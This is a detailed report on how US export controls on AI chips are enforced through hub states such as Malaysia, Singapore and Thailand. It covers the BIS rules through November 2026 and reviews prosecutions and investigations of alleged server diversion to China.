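# Enforcing AI chip export controls through transshipment hubs with weak inspection capacity

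## How AI chips are sold abroad and what the controls require

AI chips are advanced processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. American firms, above all Nvidia and AMD, design most of the leading ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China to slow Chinese military and surveillance work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls, which cover both chips sold alone and chips already built into servers.

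Many AI chips go first to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other hub states, which handle a lot of trade and from which goods can easily be shipped onward. Most of this is ordinary commerce, but some chips end up in China without the licence that US law requires. Export officials use the term diversion for sending a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that its licence or declaration did not name. Customs officers in a busy hub open only a small fraction of the cargo, and a server full of restricted chips looks much like any other, so the controls depend heavily on what sellers know about their buyers.

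### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs chips such as the H100 in California. A foundry, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, prints the design onto silicon, and a packaging firm joins the chip to its memory and tests it. A server builder then mounts the chips, commonly eight at a time, in a machine with its own cooling and network connections. The largest cloud companies buy these servers directly from the builder. Smaller customers tend to go through a distributor, which buys servers in bulk, or a reseller, which buys from the distributor to supply a particular customer. A data centre operator then installs the servers and either uses them or rents out their computing power.

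US law formally places the same duty on every seller, however many times a controlled chip has been resold. No seller may pass the chip on without a licence if they know it is going to a forbidden user, and "knowledge" here includes awareness that this is highly probable.

Each resale makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for where the chips end up. The server builder has a contract with the distributor, and perhaps a signed statement about who will use the machines, but it has no contract with the reseller's customer and no right to visit that customer's premises. The reseller knows the customer, but may be a small company with no office in the United States and little reason to question the customer closely. BIS can therefore punish the server builder more easily than the reseller, even though the reseller knows more about where the chips end up. If a server later turns up in China,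 each seller can point to its buyer's assurances, and investigators have to prove what that seller knew on the day of the sale.

### One shipment through Kuala Lumpur

A Malaysian distributor might order twenty Taiwanese-built servers with Nvidia chips for a data centre in the southern state of Johor. The servers would land at Kuala Lumpur International Airport.

US law treats the servers' flight from Taiwan to Malaysia as a re-export, which means sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another, even though the servers may never have been in the United States. A flight from California would count as an export. The distributor files an import declaration, Malaysian customs releases the servers, and a lorry takes them to Johor. If the distributor then sells them to a second Malaysian firm, they cross no border and no customs officer sees a form, but US law treats the sale as a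 "transfer (in-country)" and the same licence rules apply.

Suppose the buyer is in Jakarta and the servers are flown there through Kuala Lumpur. If they stay on board while the aircraft refuels, they are in transit. If ground staff move them to another flight, this is transshipment, which means moving goods through one country on the way to another, often without formal import. In both cases, BIS treats Indonesia as the destination, and any licence has to cover a buyer there.

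The servers may wait between flights in a free trade zone, an area with lighter customs formalities, often at a port or airport. Governments set up these zones to spare traders duty and delay on cargo that is only passing through. Firms there can store, repack and resell goods without importing them, which leaves export control officials with a less complete record. Malaysia's import statistics may never show the servers, although Malaysia now requires its own permit for US-origin AI chips that leave or pass through the country.

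Diversion can happen at any of these points. The servers meant for Johor might fly to Shenzhen instead. Or they might reach Johor as declared and be diverted without leaving Malaysia, when the distributor sells them to a Chinese company's local subsidiary. An airport inspector has some chance of catching the shipment to Shenzhen, but to discover the sale in Johor, someone has to visit the data centre and ask who owns the machines.

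### Why a reseller abroad has to care

US jurisdiction attaches to the chip, although US officers cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia or arrest anyone there. Goods made in the United States stay subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, wherever they travel. Under the foreign direct product rule, goods made elsewhere can also be covered if their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. This rule brings a chip made in Taiwan under American control. The first AI chip controls bound foreign persons as well as Americans, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). A chip stays subject to the regulations even when it is built into a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026).

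Two recent settlements in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) illustrate how far the controls reach. In June 2026 Robert Bosch, a German engineering group, agreed to pay about $36 million over roughly $72 million in sales of sensors and automotive software to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and its affiliates. The goods were foreign-made, and Bosch shipped them from outside the United States. In February Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to Korea for assembly and then on to a restricted company in China without a licence. That penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows.

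Neither case concerned AI chips. Both companies are large and have a great deal to lose in the American market, and Bosch reported itself. A trading firm with a rented office and no American assets can more or less ignore a fine. The stronger measure against such a firm is the Entity List, a register of companies and people to whom nobody may send specified US-controlled goods without a licence, which BIS generally refuses. A listing cuts off the reseller's supply, because Nvidia, the server builders and their distributors all risk penalties if they keep selling to it, but it does not make the reseller a criminal in its own country. BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on 23 November 2026, according to the running summary of federal notices attached to Policy Risk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

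The owners of a listed firm can get around the restrictions by trading through another firm. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. It suspended that extension less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier describes in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The suspension now ends on 10 January 2027, according to Policy Risk.

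BIS can also carry out end-use checks, which are visits or enquiries, before or after shipment, to confirm who has an item and what they use it for. Export control officers, the BIS officials posted abroad, carry out many of these checks and need the host government's cooperation to do so. A rule of October 2022 gave BIS some leverage because the United States may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent the checks, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

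### The rules from October 2022 to July 2026

BIS's first controls on AI chips, released on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China. Whether a chip counted as advanced depended on its computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions that computed as fast as before but exchanged data more slowly, and so fell outside the controls.

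BIS revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The revision dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. The change was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

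Two other changes in that revision matter more for hub states. First, BIS extended the licence requirement beyond China to close off transshipment points, adding 43 countries by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The list included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but not Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. Second, BIS introduced a headquarters test, which required a licence for delivery anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its head office in China. BIS applied a presumption of denial to these companies, meaning it would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave it good reason not to. It applied a presumption of approval to other buyers in the newly added countries outside the arms-embargoed group.

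In Southeast Asia, this meant that a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia could buy restricted chips without a US licence, as long as the seller did not know that a forbidden user was behind the purchase. BIS therefore had no application to examine before the chips left. For the next three years, it relied on sellers' diligence and on what it could find out afterwards.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to close this gap with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers and exceptions for trusted destinations and small orders. It would also have controlled some AI models' weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Industry and several allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced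 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it for eighteen months.

Policy towards China itself then loosened. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee going to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule that followed, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), appeared in mid-January and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. The conditions are fairly demanding. According to the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States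 must also test the product. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, so smugglers have most to gain from those.

The non-enforcement announcement of May 2025 left some exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, even if it takes delivery in Singapore, the UAE or Malaysia, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain in *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* that the headquarters test dates from 2023, so dropping a 2025 rule could not have removed it. The guidance made no new law, and the fact that BIS had to issue it suggests that many sellers had been looking only at the delivery address.

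Unlike the other hubs, the UAE was moved by BIS into a group of favoured trading partners on 10 July 2026. BIS cited the country's military cooperation with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. The change allowed the UAE government and certain approved companies to receive AI chips without a licence.

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on publication three days later. An interim final rule is binding immediately, but the public can still comment on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS confirms that the rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. In an unusual arrangement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US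 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign that the government was split over whether to have such a rule.

The central change for physical diversion is a licence requirement for AI chips going to, or changing hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS justifies the requirement by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS will decide applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it will weigh the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian buyer's chance of a licence therefore depends partly on the quality of Malaysian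 inspection, which the buyer can do little to change. A halt in shipments followed the rule, even though goods already on their way could proceed under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days.

Suppliers can ship chips without a licence to recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there. The exemption depends on the recipient, so it does not cover an American company's sales to a Malaysian buyer. For exempt shipments, the supplier must report to BIS every month on the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, and the type and quantity of chips. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Johor while a Malaysian-owned competitor there waits for a licence decision.

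The UAE is not among the five countries, but it does not have a general exemption either. Chips going there need a licence unless the transaction involves only pre-approved entities, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of approval, according to another firm, A&O Shearman, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The table shows how successive rules have treated three buyers of restricted chips. It excludes buyers on the Entity List and special cases such as supercomputers.

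| Period | Malaysian-owned firm in Malaysia | Malaysian branch of a Chinese-headquartered firm | UAE-owned firm in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | No general licence requirement | No general licence requirement | No general licence requirement |
| November 2023 to November 2026 | No licence requirement that BIS enforced | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of approval; from July 2026 none for approved recipients |
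| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence, case by case | Licence, presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some weaker chips | Licence, presumption of approval; none for pre-approved recipients |

The other main part of the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

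Total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, or fewer than a hundred eight-chip servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same chip count from the news site TechCrunch. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and observes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed small orders of more than twice that size without a licence.

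Operators cannot stay under the limit by spreading machines across sites, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network. BIS also counts indirect access, so a Singaporean customer that trains a model for a Chinese company brings the data centre within the rule, even if the data centre is American-owned. The one exemption is for computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network, and the supplier has to file a report to use the exemption.

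Several provisions address the weakening of responsibility after resale. A supplier must now obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, as Holland & Knight reads the rule, so a seller can no longer protect itself by not asking. The supplier must also warn the buyer that a later change of use may need permission. Such a change counts as a transfer even if the servers never move, and whoever holds them at the time must seek any permission needed, even if they had no part in the original purchase. These provisions give BIS better grounds for a penalty, but the information still comes from the data centre, and a supplier in Taiwan or California has limited means of checking it.

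Data centres that already served Chinese-headquartered companies on a significant scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, although A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

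The rule also contains a warning to governments. The journalist Alina Maria Stan reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that its possible responses include import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations. Import restrictions are the most serious threat to a trading economy because they could affect goods unrelated to chips. BIS has not said how it would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that lacks the inspectors to find it.

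### Renting computing power is a different problem

A Chinese company can use AI chips without possessing them by renting time on servers in Johor or Singapore. It sends its data over the internet and receives a trained model in return. The servers stay at the location listed in the export papers, so an inspector who counted every machine would find none missing. An inspection can reveal physical diversion, the smuggling of the hardware itself, because the smuggled machines would be missing from the site.

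Until November 2026 such rental was largely lawful, or at least almost everyone treated it as lawful. BIS had advised that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The 2023 headquarters test covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China but did not mention computing power delivered as a service. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, as a result, demand in China fell as the controls tightened, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (*Business Standard*, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

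BIS now maintains that some of this was never allowed. In the preamble to the November rule, it argues that "for an entity" always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company and data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It advises firms that broke this requirement to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls BIS's assertions about past deployments significant but contestable. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access and that Congress has not passed. This weakens BIS's position, because it would have had little need for the bill if it already had that authority. Parts of the new rule are open to the same doubt, since BIS is relying on the existing statute to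 regulate a service.

The two routes also affect each other. While rental was cheap and apparently legal, Chinese firms had less reason to pay a smuggler's premium, as National Law Review notes in passing. If the November rule works as intended, some rental demand will have to go elsewhere. Chinese-made chips, licensed H200s and rentals below the threshold can meet part of it, and smuggled hardware may well meet some of the rest.

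## What court cases and investigations show about diversion through third countries

Most of the public detail about how AI servers are diverted from their declared routes comes from prosecutors in the United States and Singapore. Their charging documents include dates, prices and alleged lies that trade statistics don't record, but they give only the prosecution's account. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, while the claims against the rest remain allegations.

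Most of the cases involve what looks like a front company. A firm in a hub state buys servers in its own name, tells the supplier it will use them itself, and sends them on towards China. Investigators also suspect that a genuine data centre operator may use some of its servers and send the rest on. That would be harder to detect, because a visitor would find a working data centre full of the right machines.

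### The Super Micro indictment, step by step

The largest case by value concerns servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server builder. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to NonPro Archive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

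The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China and told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro. Super Micro's staff had to approve each allocation, so the defendants and Company-1 allegedly prepared documents for them naming Company-1 as the end user, which is the central false statement in the case.

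The servers then largely followed the route in the paperwork. They were often assembled in the United States, then sent to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1. As documented, the sale to Company-1 needed no US licence at the time. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers to hide what they were and shipped them to China, and nobody involved had a licence for that shipment.

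Company-1's orders grew large enough to worry Super Micro's compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and began audits. According to NonPro Archive, Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors checking whether the servers were still in the hub.

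Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often mistake for the value smuggled to China. The only sum the Justice Department ties directly to diversion is at least $510 million, for servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If the allegations are right, the total diverted lies between these two figures. Exporters expected to have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May, which may explain the rush to ship.

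Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is the best support so far for the prosecutors' account, since he allegedly handled both the orders and the concealment. But the terms of his plea agreement are secret, and his plea does not bind a jury hearing the case against anyone else. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

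Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court set his trial for 2 November 2026, and a German investors' page, *Super Micro Aktie*, reports that it opened that day. Chang was still a fugitive in October. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the men deceived the company too. The company has cut ties with all three, and its independent directors have hired outside lawyers and accountants to investigate.

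The indictment does not charge Company-1. Press reports in May 2026 named a Bangkok firm as the intermediary. Tom's Hardware reports that a Thai company received the servers and passed them to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving any banned Nvidia hardware. The indictment names neither the Bangkok firm nor Alibaba, so both identifications rest on press reporting.

### Earthmade and other American exporters

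On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company in the City of Industry, California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The servers contained Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Lui allegedly gave American manufacturers documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send the servers there and on to China. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that the customer was the Chinese government. Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to launder money, and smuggling.

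According to prosecutors' account in STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026), Lui told a co-conspirator in January 2024 that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers. His email included a compliance form in which the Malaysian company acknowledged that it could not send the servers to restricted destinations. Lui then ordered 27 of them for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and a packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur.

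Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, a co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If so, someone in the Malaysian government had the information more than two years before American prosecutors brought charges. It is unclear which agency the official worked for or what they did with the message. Malaysia may have had no offence to pursue. As late as June 2025, its trade ministry said that AI servers were not on the country's list of controlled goods, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026).

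Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. In 2025, federal agents arrested the owners of ALX Solutions, another Californian exporter. Investigators identified at least 20 ALX shipments to forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). Unlike the shipping companies that paid Earthmade, these forwarders never paid for the goods. Companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid instead, including $1 million in a single payment. A bank could have seen that the payers were not the recipients, but a customs officer in Singapore would have had only the forwarder's name and a description of the cargo.

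Thailand and Malaysia also appear in a Florida case against two Americans and two Chinese nationals. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that their alleged front company, Janford Realtor, did no property business. Prosecutors describe four exports, the first two of which included about 400 A100 chips, and allege that the defendants used false contracts and made false statements about the destination. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another case, in which three men allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship through Thailand. The charge is conspiracy, so prosecutors can bring it even if no chips reached Thailand.

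Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Hao Global was a front company with almost no assets, and companies and people tied to China paid more than $50 million toward the purchases. The shipping papers falsely described the chips as other computer parts. American officers could seize some of the chips because they were still in the United States, and the US attorney said that investigators had kept about $100 million worth from leaving the country, as KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports.

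### The Aperia cases in Singapore

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia. By 13 November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The case centres on the Aperia Group, and three of the people charged are its former chief executive (Alan Wei Zhaolun), finance chief (Jenny Lim) and head of sales (Aaron Woon Guo Jie). The other two are Chinese nationals, Li Ming and Shi Bingzhe.

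Between November 2023 and February 2025, the three Aperia executives allegedly told server suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. This alleged false statement closely resembles the one in the Super Micro indictment. *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026) identifies the suppliers as Dell, Super Micro and Asustek, a Taiwanese computer maker. Prosecutors treat these firms as the victims and do not accuse them or Nvidia of wrongdoing. Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026, and his lawyer said the charges were incorrect.

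Prosecutors have given more detail about where the servers went next on paper. Aperia International allegedly sold 917 of them in 41 transactions to two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. He faces 41 charges, one for each transaction, and each carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors allege that he had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. The authorities say only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips. If each held eight, the total would be about 7,300.

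The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and their final destination is still publicly unknown. The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* cites the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, as saying that it was not clear whether they had stayed in Malaysia. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have charged fraud and money laundering instead of an export offence. They can win by proving that Aperia lied to Dell about the end user, wherever the servers ended up. A conviction would therefore not establish that any chips reached China.

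The fraud charges give Singapore tools that a customs penalty might not. Police have blocked the sale of a house valued at S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, according to Head Topics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. Getting evidence from abroad has been harder. The home affairs ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given its investigators only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. The company replied that it had been responsive. An American server builder has strong reasons to cooperate with BIS, but much weaker ones to cooperate with the police of a country where it sells through distributors.

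### What a customs officer in the hub could have seen

The front-company cases follow much the same sequence. The table lists the records each step would normally leave and what a customs officer in the hub state could have learned from them.

| Alleged step | Record it leaves | What hub customs could see |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer in China orders through a broker | Private messages | Nothing |
| The front company tells the supplier that it is the end user | Purchase order, end-user statement, perhaps a lease | Nothing, unless the supplier or BIS shares the papers |
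| The servers arrive in the hub | Import declaration and air waybill | The importer, value and quantity, all of which may be accurate |
| A logistics firm stores and repacks the servers | Warehouse and handling records | Little, unless officers visit the warehouse |
| The servers leave for China | Export declaration and the cargo itself | The stated contents and destination, and the machines if an officer opens the boxes |
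| The buyer pays | Bank transfers | Nothing |

A customs officer in the hub has the best chance of catching diversion when the servers leave, because the front company must then declare their destination and contents or lie to the hub state. But even a truthful declaration might not have helped before the hubs changed their laws. If a hub did not control AI chips, an officer who read "servers, Shenzhen" on an export form had no obvious reason to hold the shipment. Malaysia has required a permit for such shipments only since July 2025, after much of the alleged conduct in these cases.

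An officer could have compared imports with exports without opening a box. At the price Earthmade paid, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers. Newer models cost more, so the number in the Super Micro case was probably lower, but it was still a lot of heavy equipment for one company to receive and send away within about three weeks. An importer that claims to be building a data centre should not be exporting servers as fast as it imports them. To notice this, customs would have to match import and export records, which would fail if a different company filed the export declaration or the goods never left a free trade zone. It would also help to know what the importer had told the supplier, but in these cases that information was held in California and Taiwan.

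### Megaspeed and the working data centre

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia hardware for data centres in the region. It has a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Nobody had announced charges against either company by late November 2026, so the evidence about them does not come from an indictment.

The US Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed the outline of an investigation into Megaspeed in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed,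 and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The claim that Megaspeed sent chips to China still rests on suspicion and press reporting. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported servers that it had imported for local data centres. It had reached no finding by mid-November, according to Tom's Hardware, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country. The ministry also said it had never cleared either company. That is consistent with Anwar's statement, since officials may lack evidence simply because they have not yet matched the imported machines to those on site.

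Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and that it has cooperated with BIS inspections. It has hired an American law firm to count its AI chips and assess its compliance, but it has not disclosed how many chips it owns, which models they are, or what BIS examined. The count could do much to settle the matter if the firm checks serial numbers against sales records from Nvidia and the server builders. A total alone would be less useful because nobody outside the company knows what it should be.

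BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised uses or users. To list a company, BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a risk exists, and does not have to prove a past shipment in court. Suppliers had a 30-day grace period for goods already in transit. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports complaints from Senator Pete Ricketts and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the Commerce Department had taken too long. Other suppliers had no public warning about Megaspeed for about two years after the investigation began.

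Specialists disagree about how much the listing changes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, noticed that BIS had left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. He argued that without it the listing would have almost no effect on purchases of Nvidia chips, because most of them come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes this, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the listing still turns a case-by-case licence decision into a likely refusal. The omission would then matter mainly for weaker foreign-made chips.

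If the suspicions about Megaspeed are right, its case would require a different kind of check from the Super Micro or Aperia cases. A front company has no use for the servers, so an inspector can check for one by asking to see them running and asking who the customers are. A cloud company could pass that check by showing thousands of machines at work for real customers, even if others were missing. The inspector would have to compare every serial number with the purchase records, and do so again later. The operator may also move machines between sites or replace old ones for ordinary reasons, which complicates the comparison.

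### A rack traced from Shanghai to Malaysia

Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese server builder, confirmed on 30 November 2026 that one of its racks had turned up in a Shanghai data centre. The rack was an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 Blackwell chips. Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to a unit it had delivered to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Smaller deliveries to the same customer followed.

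Gigabyte says it held all required export permits and that the buyer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations. It has asked the buyer for an explanation and will stop supplying the buyer if the agreement was broken. Gigabyte has not named the buyer, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a front company or a real operator. Financing documents connect the rack to a Shanghai site associated with a former Megaspeed executive, but Megaspeed says this person left in August 2025, before the delivery to Malaysia. This reported link to one individual does not show that Megaspeed handled the rack.

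Seventy-two chips is a small quantity compared with the hundreds of servers in the other cases, but the rack is unusually good physical evidence because its serial number links a specific machine in China to a specific sale in a hub state. Investigators in the Super Micro and Earthmade cases have relied heavily on emails, purchase records and bank transfers. However, serial numbers helped only after someone had found the machine in Shanghai. Under the signed agreement, Gigabyte had grounds to complain but no way of knowing that the rack had moved.

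Malaysian officials had no way of knowing either. After Gigabyte's announcement, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer-check records so that the authorities could monitor how the chips were used. Malaysia's permit requirement was already in force when the rack arrived, but officials learn about an export under that system only if the exporter applies for a permit or officers stop the shipment. A list of buyers would tell them where to look.

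### How far the cases can be trusted

These schemes were all detected, and they may differ from those that were not. An investigation usually needs an informant, a careless email or a payment through an American bank. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, and the Megaspeed inquiry grew out of monitoring by the Commerce Department. Neither began with a customs inspection in a hub, although Malaysian officers have made seizures at airports. A small, careful group that bought from a distributor in Asia and paid through Asian banks would leave American investigators far less evidence.

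The cases also lean towards people whom prosecutors can reach. Lui, Hsu, Liaw and the owners of ALX Solutions all lived in the United States. Chang, who is from Taiwan, has stayed out of reach. The public record therefore contains plenty about American exporters, much less about the firms that received the servers in Malaysia or Thailand, and almost nothing about the final buyers. This does not show that Americans organise most of the trade. Similarly, Malaysia may come up often because the route is popular or because investigators have been looking there.

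The dollar values in these cases measure different things, so their sum would have no clear meaning. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is what Company-1 bought, while the $160 million in the Hao Global case includes chips that never left the United States. Aperia allegedly deceived Super Micro too, so Super Micro's servers appear in separate investigations on two continents. The share of all diversion that authorities catch also can't be calculated from the number of cases, so national estimates have to start from other data.

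A prosecutor's account may also change when challenged. Defence lawyers have not yet been able to test most of these documents in open court, and prosecutors chose the published email excerpts. Sun's and Hsu's guilty pleas are stronger evidence than an untested charge because each man accepted criminal liability. But defendants usually plead guilty in the hope of a lighter sentence, and they have little reason to dispute details that hardly affect it.

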